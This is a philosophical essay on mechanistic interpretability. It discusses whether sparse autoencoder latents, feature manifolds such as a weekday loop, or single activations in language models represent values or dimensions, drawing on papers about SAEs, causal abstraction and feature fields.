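In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use, with SAEs of up to 34 million latents. They warned that the set of latents was still incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to check whether the latents captured the model's computations.

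### The case for single units

One advantage of SAEs is that researchers don't have to guess beforehand what a network represents. Bricken and colleagues found three latents for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. One responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third had no obvious pattern at first, but they found that it responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Researchers would probably not have thought to train a probe for that.

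Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) had a similar experience in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. They made little progress with probes at first, because they were probing for quantities that the model did not represent cleanly. Latents then led them to the right quantities. Researchers can now also search for manifolds automatically, but even this search can start from single units, since the method in Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* groups SAE latents that tend to be active in related patterns.

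Many contents also don't seem to lie on a dimension. A text either mentions the Golden Gate Bridge or doesn't, and the bridge isn't a value between two other bridges. Templeton and colleagues did find some gradation in the bridge latent, whose strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other monuments and similar bridges. This might reflect the model's confidence, how central the bridge is to the text, or an imperfect SAE, none of which requires a curve.

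Even when a content lies on a dimension, a latent that is active over a limited range carries information about that range. We can calculate this information in the same way as for a content that is simply present or absent, such as Arabic script. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent is active. Arabic script is therefore about 620 times as probable as usual when the latent is active. This figure doesn't depend on any other latent, because their SAE computes each latent's strength from the activation alone, with a weighted sum and a cut-off at zero.

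In some SAEs, though, a latent's activity depends on how strong the other latents are. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) looks for latents associated with recurring habits in generated prose, using an SAE that keeps only the 64 strongest of its 82,944 latents on each token. A latent can therefore drop out because others are stronger, but it can still be informative when it is active.

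The unit-label view also fits how later layers work, since each layer begins by computing weighted sums of its inputs. A neuron whose weights line up with one direction can respond to that direction in a single step. Elhage and colleagues point out that this would not be possible if the network represented the feature nonlinearly.

Experiments show that single directions can affect outputs, but they don't fully establish that later layers normally use them one at a time. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic latent's contribution from the activation, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. This is good evidence that the direction matters, but their model had only one layer, so the experiment couldn't show how later layers use it. Templeton and colleagues used a model with many layers, but they made it describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge by setting the bridge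 latent to ten times its highest recorded value, far outside the range of ordinary processing.

Finally, researchers can test labels one at a time. Templeton and colleagues noticed a latent that was active on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in a Python program. It was also active on the same mistake in two other programming languages and on division by zero, so it wasn't specific to Python or to spelling. It was inactive on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it wasn't a general detector of typing errors. They concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code. When they strengthened the latent on correct code, the model produced an error message. When they gave it a large negative value on faulty code, the model produced the output the code would have given without the bug.

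They did all this without knowing what the neighbouring latents represented. Their label was also broad, so the result supports the unit-vehicle claim better than the narrow-label claim.

### How a language model writes and scores a label

Nobody can study millions of latents by hand like this. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the work by having GPT-4 describe every neuron in GPT-2. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets out a typical version for latents:

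1. Run the model on 64-token fragments from 50,000 lines of web text, and record the latent's strength on each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
2. Take the 20 fragments with the highest strengths and show five of them, with the numbers, to GPT-4. It writes a description of when the latent is active.
3. Give only the description to a second model, GPT-3.5, along with ten other fragments. Five of these activate the latent strongly, and five are random. The second model predicts the latent's strength on every token.
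4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. This is the label's score.

Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* reports that labels for the neurons in one layer that Bills and colleagues examined scored only 0.147 on average, where a perfect label would score 1.

The choice of texts affects the label. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found that descriptions written from the strongest examples are concise but often miss the weaker ones, while those written from examples across the whole range can be too vague. Bricken and colleagues had already tried to avoid inflated scores by testing each description on texts from across the range, with 540 token-level predictions per latent.

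Paulo and colleagues also replaced predicting activation strengths with a yes-or-no test. A latent is inactive on almost all text, so they reason that a label should mainly help predict whether the latent is active at all. In "detection" scoring, a model is given a label and several texts and picks the texts that activate the latent. In "fuzzing", the model judges whether the highlighted words in each text are the ones that activate the latent. A label that describes the right words but not their contexts scores better on fuzzing than on detection.

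This scoring method suits a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, but it doesn't count predictions of how strongly a latent is active. When activations lie along a curve, that strength may help show where on the curve an activation is.

The choice of inactive texts also affects how well a label scores. Suppose someone labels a Tuesday latent "days of the week". If the test uses 50 texts about Tuesday and 50 random texts that mention no day, the label sorts all 100 correctly. If the inactive texts mention other days, it sorts only the 50 Tuesday texts correctly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test that includes harder cases like these, using inactive texts that activate a latent with a similar direction. Two language models write the descriptions, and each tests the other's.

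Most of these scores concern the texts that activate a latent, not the latent's effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description. They therefore added a score for how well a label describes the effect of changing the latent.

Labelling is cheap enough for routine use. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a cost of about $50 to describe and score 540 latents, including $45 for scoring.

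### What researchers hope for now

Many users of SAEs still aim for one concept per latent. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, call this the ideal. They treat feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones, as a fault to correct. Their example is a "Mathematics" latent that splits into "Algebra", "Geometry" and others. They object that the narrower latents obscure the broader concept the model uses. So they accept the unit-vehicle claim but think the best label is sometimes the broader one.

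*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) includes a filter in which a language model rates whether a description gives "one clear, specific, monosemantic account" of a latent. Latents that pass this filter will look as if each has its own content, so we can't use them to estimate how common such latents are.

Researchers who work on manifolds have become more cautious. Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, call latents an "unsupervised entry point" for finding mechanisms. They think latents and curves can sometimes be equivalent descriptions, but that latents break the model into so many pieces that they impose a "complexity tax" on anyone trying to understand it. Goodfire recalls the early hope that each direction would correspond to a single concept, with its strength showing intensity or confidence, and concludes that this isn't true in general.

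### Which claims a manifold threatens

Manifolds pose the greatest challenge to the unit-vehicle claim. Suppose two latents have directions 60 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1, and an activation lies halfway between them. The SAE can reconstruct it by adding the two directions, each at a strength of 0.58. The exact position depends on both latents, because the first would also have a strength of 0.58 if the activation lay halfway to a third latent 60 degrees away on the other side. The first latent alone still shows that the activation is within 60 degrees of its direction, so it carries coarser information about a range of positions.

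An SAE could avoid this problem with one latent per value. That is feasible for the seven weekdays but much less attractive for years or character counts.

The narrow-label claim is also at risk, because on the dimension view "Tuesday" alone is an incomplete label.

Atomism can be true despite both failures. Suppose that only whole activations represent anything, and that the full label for one of them is "position in the week: Tuesday". That activation might still represent Tuesday because mentions of Tuesday cause it, and might do so even if the network had never learned the other days. A loop doesn't rule this out. Atomism does conflict with the further claim that Tuesday's point represents Tuesday partly because of its position relative to the other six days' points.

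If the other six points were moved but everything that causes Tuesday's point, and everything it causes, stayed the same, an atomist would conclude that Tuesday's point still represents Tuesday. Anyone who disagrees has to explain how its content could change when its causes and effects have not, or else argue that the network's use of the point always depends on where the others are.

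## The view that the manifold represents a dimension and its points represent values

People who hold the dimension view think seven separate labels for the weekday points don't capture what the points have in common. Researchers at Goodfire make this complaint about the SAE labels for their curve of rhyming words. Each label describes something near one point on the curve, and together the labels leave out "the underlying meaning of the manifold", which is how the words end.

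This complaint could rest on a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that each point gets its content from its place in an ordered family, so Tuesday's point represents Tuesday partly because it lies between Monday's and Wednesday's. The strong claim is that the manifold itself also represents something, the determinable, so the loop represents position in the week. One can accept the weak claim and reject the strong one, since an exam grade gets its meaning from a scale that is not itself a grade.

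### A feature as a set of values with distances

Modell and colleagues formalize the dimension view by defining a feature as a metric space, which is a set of values with distances between them. A feature that can only be present or absent, such as the Eiffel Tower, is a set with one member.

The ordinary linear representation hypothesis gives each feature a fixed direction. Modell and colleagues let the direction vary with the text:

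Ψ(*x*) = *ρ*₁(*x*)*v*₁(*x*) + *ρ*₂(*x*)*v*₂(*x*) + …

Here Ψ(*x*) is the activation for a text *x*. Each *ρ* measures how strongly a feature is present, and each *v* is an arrow of length 1 whose direction represents the feature's value. The arrow lies in the feature's own subspace, which is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin. For a sentence about a red bus on a Tuesday, one term of the sum would have an arrow for red and another an arrow for Tuesday. If a feature has only one value, its arrow never changes, and its term is the same as in the ordinary hypothesis.

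Modell and colleagues assume that a continuous function gives every value its own arrow, which they call the continuous correspondence hypothesis. They also assume that the set of values is compact, which roughly means that it includes its endpoints and doesn't extend to infinity. Such a function has a continuous inverse, by a standard result in topology, so the values and the arrows have the same topology. An interval of years has to become a curve with two ends, and a circle of hues has to become a closed loop. The curve and the loop can bend and stretch, but they can't break or cross themselves.

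We learn almost nothing about the seven days from this result, though, because every function on a set of seven separate members is continuous. Any seven different arrows would satisfy the hypothesis, even in a scrambled order. Explaining why the days lie in calendar order requires a further assumption about distances.

### Whether distances match

Modell and colleagues' second hypothesis is that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of two arrows depends only on the distance *d* between the values, and falls as *d* grows. For arrows of length 1, cosine similarity is the dot product. In symbols, the similarity is *g*(*d*²), where *g*′(0), the slope of *g* at zero, is negative. They prove that any path along the manifold is then √(−2*g*′(0)) times as long as the matching path through the values.

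The proof uses the fact that the squared straight-line distance between two arrows of length 1 is 2 minus twice their similarity. When two values are a small distance *d* apart, the similarity of their arrows is about 1 + *g*′(0)*d*², so the straight-line distance between the arrows is about √(−2*g*′(0)) × *d*. If we cut a path into tiny steps, each step is stretched by this same factor, so the whole path is too.

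We can apply this to the idealised weekday circle if we treat time in the week as continuous. Two moments *d* days apart have a similarity of cos(2π*d*/7), and the factor is 2π/7, or about 0.90, which is the length of one day along the circumference.

Modell and colleagues tested both hypotheses on years, dates and colours. For the years of the twentieth century, they took activations from the seventh layer of GPT-2 and used an SAE to isolate the part for years. They linked each activation to its ten nearest neighbours and measured how far each year was from 1900 along these links. They then compared the order of the years along the curve with calendar order. Kendall's rank correlation was 0.97 and Spearman's was over 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. This is strong evidence that the years lie in order along the curve.

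Distances along the curve did not match ordinary calendar distances, because recent years were further apart on the curve than early ones. Modell and colleagues then tried the logarithm of 2019 minus the year, because OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. On this scale, distances between values had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the curve. The decade from 1989 to 1999 is about 4.6 times as long on this scale as the decade from 1900 to 1910.

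They chose the logarithmic scale after the first one failed, and tested it on the same data. Some distance will always fit perfectly, because the distance between two years can be defined as the length of the curve between them. The logarithmic scale is more convincing than a distance defined this way because it is simple and its reference date comes from the model's history. A better test would be to predict the scale for a model with a different release date. The two scales also count as different features by Modell and colleagues' definition, because their distances differ, although both put the years in the same order.

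For dates and colours, Modell and colleagues used text embeddings from an OpenAI model, lists of numbers that each summarise a whole text. Both sets formed rough loops, and the hues followed the order of the colour wheel. Dates passed the distance test with a correlation of 0.97, but the evidence for colours was weak. To get these results, the researchers had to reduce the embeddings to a few dimensions, and the dimensions they discarded often had clear structure too. They suspect that similarity in meaning is much richer than distance around a simple circle.

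### Feature fields

In Modell and colleagues' scheme, a text has at most one value for each feature. *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields* (Yocum, Allen and colleagues, 2026) studies feature fields, which are features that assign a number to every point of a space. If a text mentions a meeting "early next week", a variable for the day would have to take a single value, such as Tuesday, while a field could give every day its own probability, high for Monday and Tuesday and low for the rest.

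In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) explain how to read such a field from an activation. Each point of the space has its own linear probe, and the field's value at that point is the dot product of the activation with the probe. On the idealised weekday circle, we can use each day's direction as its probe. An activation at Tuesday's point then gives the highest value for Tuesday and lower values for days further away.

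Yocum and colleagues prove that the geometry of the probes determines which fields a network can represent linearly. Suppose the days of the week lie on a circle, and a text leaves open whether a meeting is on Monday or Thursday. If the activation is the sum of those two points, the field is 0.10 for Monday and Thursday but 0.40 for Tuesday and Wednesday, so it peaks on two days that the text rules out. With probes in a single plane, a field can have only one peak, so the network needs probes that extend into more dimensions to represent "Monday or Thursday".

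Modell and colleagues give a similar reason why manifolds bend. A simple arc is enough if later layers need only the value itself, but if they also need to compute its square or cube with a weighted sum, the curve has to extend into more dimensions.

Sarfati and colleagues looked for a field in Llama-3.2-1B. They gave the model long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve, and its predictions for the next number came to match that curve. They then trained probes to identify the average of the numbers from an activation, choosing among nine averages from 300 to 700. The probes were right 87 per cent of the time at the first layer and 99 per cent at the last. Probes for neighbouring averages were similar, and the probe for 350 could be estimated from those for 300 and 400 without training it. The researchers point out that probes for cats, dogs, horses and raccoons would not be related in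 this way, because the animals don't form a natural series.

This supports the weak claim, since the probes form an ordered family. But lists with similar averages also share many numbers, so similar texts might be enough to explain the similar probes.

Sarfati and colleagues describe a field as a "higher-level concept", such as the number system, and a single number as a lower-level one. A field can involve a whole dimension without the strong claim being true, even though this description sounds like that claim. One activation has a number for every point of the space, so the dimension is part of what that activation represents, and the manifold doesn't need a content of its own.

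### Variables and their values

Causal abstraction is a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. An algorithm for answering "What day is two days after Monday?" might have three variables: the starting day, the number of days to add and the answer. A researcher pairs each variable with a part of the network and chooses a function that maps the part's state to a value of the variable. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls this pairing an alignment. The parts can't overlap. They can be neurons, or subspaces that the researcher finds by rotating the axes of activation space.

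This fits the dimension view well. The researcher would align the starting day with the plane that contains the weekday loop, and each value of that variable with a region of the plane, such as Tuesday with the region around Tuesday's point. To test the alignment, the researcher runs the model on "two days after Monday" and "two days after Friday", and copies the plane's coordinates from the second run into the first. If the alignment is right, the first run's answer changes from Wednesday to Sunday. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention, and score an alignment by how often the network and the algorithm give the same answer after a swap.

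The function from states to values can also merge values. *Causal Abstraction* uses the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, saying that it did so because the target was crimson is misleading, since it would have pecked at a scarlet one too. Likewise, if later layers treated Saturday and Sunday alike, the value that explained their behaviour would be "weekend". A region of the loop can therefore represent something less specific than a day.

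In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) suggest that a part of a network inherits its content from the variable it is aligned with. They take up Nicholas Shea's idea that a vehicle could be a set of points in the space of possible states. They give three conditions for a vehicle to represent a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the vehicle can misrepresent the property.

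The region around Tuesday's point could meet all three conditions. It would misrepresent the day, for example, if the text were about Wednesday but the activation fell in Tuesday's region. The whole loop is the same whichever day a text mentions, so it carries no information about which day that is and can't get the day wrong. It could still misrepresent the week, for instance if Thursday's and Friday's points were swapped. The strong claim therefore makes most sense if the loop is something like a map of the week rather than a very general label for the day in the text.

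### How the other days could matter to Tuesday

Philosophers have given reasons to think that relations between vehicles matter to what they represent. In *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning*, Swoyer (1991) argues that when a representation shares the structure of its target, one can draw conclusions about the target by reasoning about the representation. For example, someone with a map can compare two routes without walking either. Similarly, a network could add three days to Tuesday by rotating the point for Tuesday around the loop.

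This kind of calculation offers an answer to the atomist, who asks how moving the other six points could change what Tuesday's point represents. The turn gives the right day only if it ends at Friday's point. If Friday's and Saturday's points were swapped, the same turn would give "Saturday". So what the network can do with Tuesday's point depends on where the other points are.

An atomist could reply that the point would keep its content and the network would just get its sums wrong. The network could also have learned each sum separately, in which case the positions of the other points might make no difference. The argument for the weak claim is therefore strongest when a network calculates by moving around the loop, but the shape of the loop alone can't show that it does.

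In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors developed a related picture, in which concepts are regions of spaces whose dimensions are qualities such as hue or pitch. One way to draw the regions is to assign every point to the nearest typical example. On the idealised circle, each day would get an equal wedge. If there were no point for Wednesday, Tuesday's wedge would extend to where Wednesday's point had been. Which activations count as Tuesday would therefore depend on Tuesday's neighbours, although Tuesday's own point would count as Tuesday either way. In a trained network, the boundaries depend on the weights of later layers, which don't change when a researcher moves a point. The other days would matter because they influenced those weights during training.

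In *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure* (2023), Shea distinguishes organized families of representations from structural representations. Representations form an organized family when similar vehicles have similar contents, as when similar firing rates of a neuron represent similar numbers of objects. In a structural representation, the relation between the vehicles also represents something. *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs*, a commentary on Shea's work, gives the example of contour lines on a map, where the closeness of the lines represents how steep the ground is.

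The weekday points form an organized family if nearby points represent nearby days. They form a structural representation only if the distance between two points also represents the interval between two days. This could happen when a text mentions two days and the model compares their activations. The weak claim requires only an organized family, as long as belonging to the family helps determine what each point represents.

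Order alone doesn't establish that last condition. The philosopher Ruth Millikan treats a structural match between representations and the world as basic to representation, and Shea, in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, asks whether the match explains anything. One could ask the same about the years in GPT-2. Their points might lie in order on the curve even if each point got its content in some other way.

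### What the mathematics supports

The mathematics supports the weak claim. A single function covers all the values of a feature, similar values have similar directions, and researchers can work out a missing probe from its neighbours. This would be a surprising coincidence if the contents of the points were unrelated. But the order of the points may be a by-product of the model's training texts.

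The strong claim, by contrast, comes from how Modell and colleagues define a feature. They define it as the whole space of values, so in their terms a manifold that represents a feature represents a dimension. But we could instead define each year as a feature with one value, and add a table of distances between the hundred features. The activations and the rank correlations of 0.97 and over 0.99 would stay the same. Bhalla and colleagues, who also describe activations as sums of points on manifolds, say that they adopt this model for rigor and do not assert that networks satisfy it.

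Causal abstraction gives a better reason to group the days together. Suppose a researcher replaced the starting day with seven yes-or-no variables, one for each day. Each variable would need its own part of the network, but a plane has only two coordinates, however one rotates the axes. The plane can hold one variable with seven values, but not seven variables that a researcher could set separately. The grouping therefore reflects a fact about the network and not just a choice of words. But it doesn't follow that the plane or the loop represents position in the week as well as the individual days.

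A network could represent the determinable in another way. In Modell and colleagues' equation, the presence number for the weekday feature is above zero whenever a text mentions any day. A later layer that responded to that number but not to the direction of the arrow would register that the text mentions some day of the week. The vehicle would then be the length of one part of a single activation, not the loop.

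The strong claim is true only if the loop itself is a vehicle, as a map is. But Facchin, in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, requires vehicles to be concrete things that can occur in the system that uses them, and the loop's seven points never occur together.

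## The view that only the current activation represents anything

On the state-only view, only the activation that actually occurs on a manifold represents anything. When a thermometer reads 20 °C, its liquid could have stood at another height, but only its actual height is a reading. Similarly, when a model processes the word "Tuesday", only the activation at Tuesday's point on the loop occurs, so only that activation can affect what happens next.

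One can hold this view and still accept that Tuesday's point gets its content from its place among the others. Facchin separates two questions: what makes something a representation, and what makes it represent one thing rather than another. Philosophers usually appeal to a range of possible states to answer the second question. The liquid's present height is the representation, and it represents 20 °C because of how all the possible heights line up with temperatures. Facchin finds this idea in work on artificial neural networks by Paul Churchland and by Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie. In their accounts, all the states a network can be in, taken together, match the things it has learned to categorise. Likewise, the loop could explain why Tuesday's point represents Tuesday without itself representing anything.

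Someone might object that the other states are there after all, because a 20-centimetre column contains a 15-centimetre one. In *Compositionality and constituent structure in the analogue mind*, Clarke (2023) discusses a similar argument by the psychologist Susan Carey. Suppose we keep score at a football match by pouring a glass of water into a bucket for each goal. Three glassfuls include two glassfuls, so Carey would conclude that the symbol for 3 contains the symbol for 2. Clarke replies that we could also start with a full bucket and remove a glass for each goal. The water that stands for three goals would then contain the amounts that stand for four, five and six, which are not parts of three. We therefore have to treat all the water in the bucket as one representation whose parts represent nothing. The objection is even weaker for the loop, because no day's point is part of another's.

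### Photographs, maps and lists of days

The parts of a map exist at the same time. On a map of Europe, the dots for Paris and Rome are both there, so we can measure the distance between them. A thermometer shows only one reading at a time, so we can measure the distance between two readings only if someone has recorded the earlier one.

There is a good reason for Facchin's scheme to count a single thermometer as many vehicles but a heat map made from a whole grid of thermometers as one. All the readings on the heat map are available at once, so something can compare them. Maley, who likens a photograph to such a grid, finds the difference strange, but Maley's own account of how a system exploits structure relies on such comparisons. On that account, a mechanism detects that one representation stands in some relation to another and infers that the things they represent are related in a corresponding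 way. To do this, it needs both representations or a record of them.

Language models are a complicated case because they keep an activation for every token in the text. If a text says that a shop opens on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, three points of the loop occur at the same layer in the same run, and later layers can compare them. A text that listed all seven days would produce all seven points, which together could be a map of the week if the model used the distances between them, for instance to work out which days are furthest apart.

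This helps the dimension view only a little. The map would exist only while the model processed that text, but the loop is supposed to represent position in the week even when a text mentions only Tuesday. A text will rarely include every year or character count on the curve.

### What "the manifold represents the day of the week" could mean

Someone who says this might mean only that texts about different days produce different activations along the loop. Similarly, Maley says that a thermometer that could represent only 23 °C would be "rather useless" and that a normal thermometer represents a range. To support such a claim about a neural network, Maley thinks we need to see how the activation changes when the thing it supposedly represents changes, what mechanism produces the change, and what effects the change has later. People who hold the state-only view can accept all of this.

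A stronger claim is that some state of the network represents that a text refers to a day without representing which day, as when the text describes a meeting "one day next week". To show this, researchers would have to find an activation that such texts share and that differs from the activations for particular days. They would also have to show that later layers respond to it appropriately, for example by making the names of all seven days more likely.

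The claim could also be that some state represents the day of the week as a subject of thought, as when someone thinks that a week has seven days. A thermometer has no such state, because no height of its liquid represents temperature in general. One could look for such a state in a language model by asking how many days are in a week and how many months are in a year. If copying part of the activation from the months question into the days question changed the answer from seven to twelve, that part would represent what the question is about, and it could be far from the loop.

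Block (2023), in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, defines the content of a representation as the way the world has to be for the representation to be accurate. An activation that represents a meeting as being on Tuesday is accurate only if the meeting is on Tuesday, while one that represents it as being on "some day" is accurate whichever day it is on. If the loop is like a map of the week, its content is closer to "Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday" than to "day of the week".

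### Representing a day but no particular day

Philosophers of perception disagree about whether a state can represent a determinable without representing any of its determinates. *The Visual Presence of Determinable Properties* (Stazicker 2018) traces the view that it can't back to David Hume. On Stazicker's reading, Hume thought that seeing consists in having impressions present to the mind, and that an impression, like any other object, must have some exact shape and colour. An exact shape and colour must therefore be present to the mind too. The same argument fails for networks, because the exact numbers that make up an activation belong to the vehicle and don't show that its content is exact.

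Stazicker also gives a positive argument for inexact contents. In a row of lines where each is slightly longer than the one before, you can't tell any line from its neighbours, but you can see that the first and last differ. If each line looked to be an exact length, at least two neighbours would have to look different in length, and it would be hard to explain why you can't tell them apart. Stazicker proposes that each line looks to be within some range of lengths, such as 9.995 to 10.005 centimetres, and that you judge two lines to be different only when their ranges don't overlap. You can't tell neighbouring lines apart because their ranges overlap, but you can distinguish the first and last because theirs don't.

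A state can easily carry information about a determinable. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines the information in a signal by the condition at its source on which the signal's properties lawfully depend. If an activation depends in this way on the text's mentioning Tuesday, it also carries the information that the text mentions a day. Every activation on the loop therefore carries information about the determinable. A state that represents only the determinable would have to carry no more specific information about the day.

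One candidate is the presence number in Modell and colleagues' equation, which a later layer could use while ignoring the arrow for the value. On the idealised weekday circle, though, the layer couldn't do this with a single weighted sum. The seven points are evenly spaced around the origin, so their coordinates add up to zero. Any weighted sum of those coordinates therefore gives seven results that also add up to zero, so they can't all be positive.

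This problem disappears if the plane of the circle lies some distance from the origin. Every day's activation then has the same component at right angles to the plane, and a probe for that component gives the same result for all seven days. The component could represent "some day of the week", and the state-only view allows this because the component is part of a single activation. But an activation for Tuesday would have both this component and Tuesday's position on the circle. In Modell and colleagues' equation, a feature that is present always has a value, so the equation doesn't directly describe a text that leaves the day unspecified.

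Suppose a prompt says that a piano lesson is on the same day every week and breaks off just before naming the day. The activation for the last word might represent only that the lesson is on some day, or it might already represent one particular day or how likely each day is.

There is a similar dispute about human vision. Nanay's *Perceiving Indeterminately* describes a scarlet dress on a chair as the room gets lighter. John Morrison and Jessie Munton think perception assigns probabilities. For Munton, the content stays the same (that the dress is scarlet) while its probability rises. Nanay thinks the content changes from reddish to red, then to bright red, and finally to scarlet. Someone can imagine a spotted hen without imagining a particular number of spots, and someone told only that a dress is red can represent it as red without representing a particular shade. Nanay considers this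 account simpler, since there is independent evidence that we see only determinable properties outside the centre of our gaze.

Morrison objects that some shades seem likelier than others at dusk. Nanay replies that a representation of a determinable can favour some of its determinates. If you picture a red armchair, your image will tend to favour the reds you have seen on armchairs. This answers the objection but makes the two accounts harder to tell apart, because a determinable that favours some shades over others is much like a set of probabilities.

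An experiment on a language model could test whether part of an activation represents particular days or only that a lesson is on some day. One text would leave the day of the lesson completely open, and another would narrow it to Monday or Thursday. A researcher would copy the part of the activation that concerns days from the Monday-or-Thursday text into the open one. If the model then expected Monday or Thursday, the copied part must have carried information about those days. If the model still expected all seven days equally, that part probably represented only that the lesson is on some day.

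Yocum and colleagues' work on feature fields implies that the plane of the weekday circle has too few dimensions to hold these probabilities reliably. If an activation averages the points for the possible days, equal chances of Monday and Thursday put it at about (0.05, 0.22). It lands at almost exactly the same point if three-quarters of the probability is spread evenly over the whole week and the remaining quarter is split between Tuesday and Wednesday. Yet Tuesday is ruled out in the first case and is one of the two likeliest days in the second.

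### Value units and variable units

*Value units make the right connections* (Ballard, 1986) distinguishes two kinds of unit that could do the representing. A value unit stands for one value or a small range of values, and the more active it is, the more strongly that value applies. A variable unit stands for a whole dimension, and its level of activity gives the value. To represent the day of the week, a network could use seven value units or one variable unit with levels from 0 to 6. Ballard noted that neurons are only about a hundred times as fast as our fastest complex responses, which leaves time for only about a hundred steps in a row, so the brain must do a great deal in parallel. Ballard proposed that much of the cortex uses value units.

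Value units can represent several possibilities at once. If a lesson is on Monday or Thursday, the units for both days can be active. A variable unit that averaged the levels for Monday (0) and Thursday (3) would be at 1.5, between Tuesday and Wednesday. The average on the weekday circle also lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, so in this respect the plane's two coordinates behave like variable units. SAE latents are more like value units. The disadvantage of value units is that representing combinations of values takes many more of them. Giving every hour of every day its own unit would take 168 units, whereas two variable units would be enough.

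A variable unit exists whatever its activation level, and it is natural to say that it represents the day of the week. Programmers talk this way about a variable called "day" whose current value is Tuesday. The dimension view can likewise say that the plane, rather than the loop of points within it, represents position in the week. Every activation at that layer has coordinates in the plane, so the plane is available at every processing step in a way that the loop is not. This is the best version of the dimension view because it doesn't require seven states that never occur together to act as one vehicle.

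A defender of the state-only view would compare the plane to a thermometer's glass tube. Like the plane, the tube is always there, but only the height of the liquid represents the temperature.

### Codes, systems and the word "represents"

People who hold the dimension view can reply that systems and codes have contents, just as momentary states do. A fuel gauge has "fuel" printed on its dial, and its needle points to "half". The printed word describes what the gauge measures, wherever the needle is. Similarly, a plane or a loop can represent position in the week, and one activation can represent Tuesday.

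Defenders of the dimension view can also point to the weights, the fixed numbers by which a layer multiplies its input. A single set of weights could perform the rotation that adds three days to any day. Tuesday's point alone doesn't explain why training produced those weights. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, some attention heads (components that move information between tokens) act on a whole curve of character counts. On the dimension view, such weights operate on the curve as one object.

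This is good evidence that the points belong together. But for any one token, the weights multiply a single activation, and they would have multiplied a different one in the same way. A rule that applies to every day need not be about the set of days, just as a rule for doubling any number isn't about the set of numbers.

A better case for the dimension view is the table in which a language model stores a vector for every token. This table holds the vectors for all seven days at once, so if they form a loop, the whole loop is stored. When the model reads "Tuesday", it looks up only Tuesday's vector. At the output, however, it compares its last activation with a stored vector for every token, and the probability of "Tuesday" depends partly on how well the other days match. The seven vectors therefore work together to choose a day, along with the vectors for every other token. But we could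 call them a map of the week only if the model also used the distances between them.

The dispute over the loop is mostly about the word "represents". Two researchers could agree about every activation, its causes and its effects, and still disagree about whether the loop represents position in the week. If both instead called the loop a code for position in the week, their disagreement would end and their predictions would stay the same. Whether a model has a state for "some day", or one for the day of the week as a topic, is a factual question that researchers could answer by copying activations between texts.

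## What settles which dimension and which value are represented

A circle of seven evenly spaced points doesn't determine which point represents Monday or which direction is forward in time. If the shape of the weekday loop helps determine what its points represent, something else must help too.

### Fourteen ways to label a circle

Suppose you have to match the seven day names to the seven points so that neighbouring days get neighbouring points. You can put Monday on any point and Tuesday on either side of it, which fixes the rest, so 14 of the 5,040 possible labellings fit equally well.

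Seven of the fourteen labellings come from rotating the names around the circle. The other seven also involve a reflection. For example, reflecting the names across the line through Monday's point and the centre leaves Monday in place and swaps Tuesday with Sunday, Wednesday with Saturday, and Thursday with Friday. The distance between any two given days, such as Monday and Thursday, is the same under all fourteen labellings, so no calculation from distances can single out one of them.

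Watching the model do arithmetic only partly settles which point represents which day. Suppose it adds three days with the three-sevenths turn that takes Monday to Thursday. If we move every name forward by one point, the same turn takes Sunday to Wednesday, which is also three days later. If we reflect the names instead, the turn takes Monday to Friday, three days back. Knowing that the turn adds days therefore rules out the reflections but leaves seven labellings, one for each rotation.

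### Causes, effects and irregularities

The obvious way to decide which value a point represents is to look at what causes activations there. When the model is given the word "Monday", its activation is at a particular point, so we can label that point "Monday".

The relevant cause is harder to identify later in a text. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer. "Two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both contributed to the point for Wednesday, though neither contains the word "Wednesday". The relevant cause must therefore be something like the fact that the question's answer is Wednesday.

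An activation's effects can also settle what it represents. When the activation is at Wednesday's point on the loop, the model gives most of the probability to "Wednesday" and most of the remainder to the neighbouring days. Wurgaft and colleagues found that these output probabilities also form a loop, and that distances along the activation and output loops have a correlation of 0.99. On perfectly regular loops, though, the correlation would be just as high if we paired each day's activation with the next day's output. The useful evidence is that the output probabilities for each day's activation peak on the name of a day.

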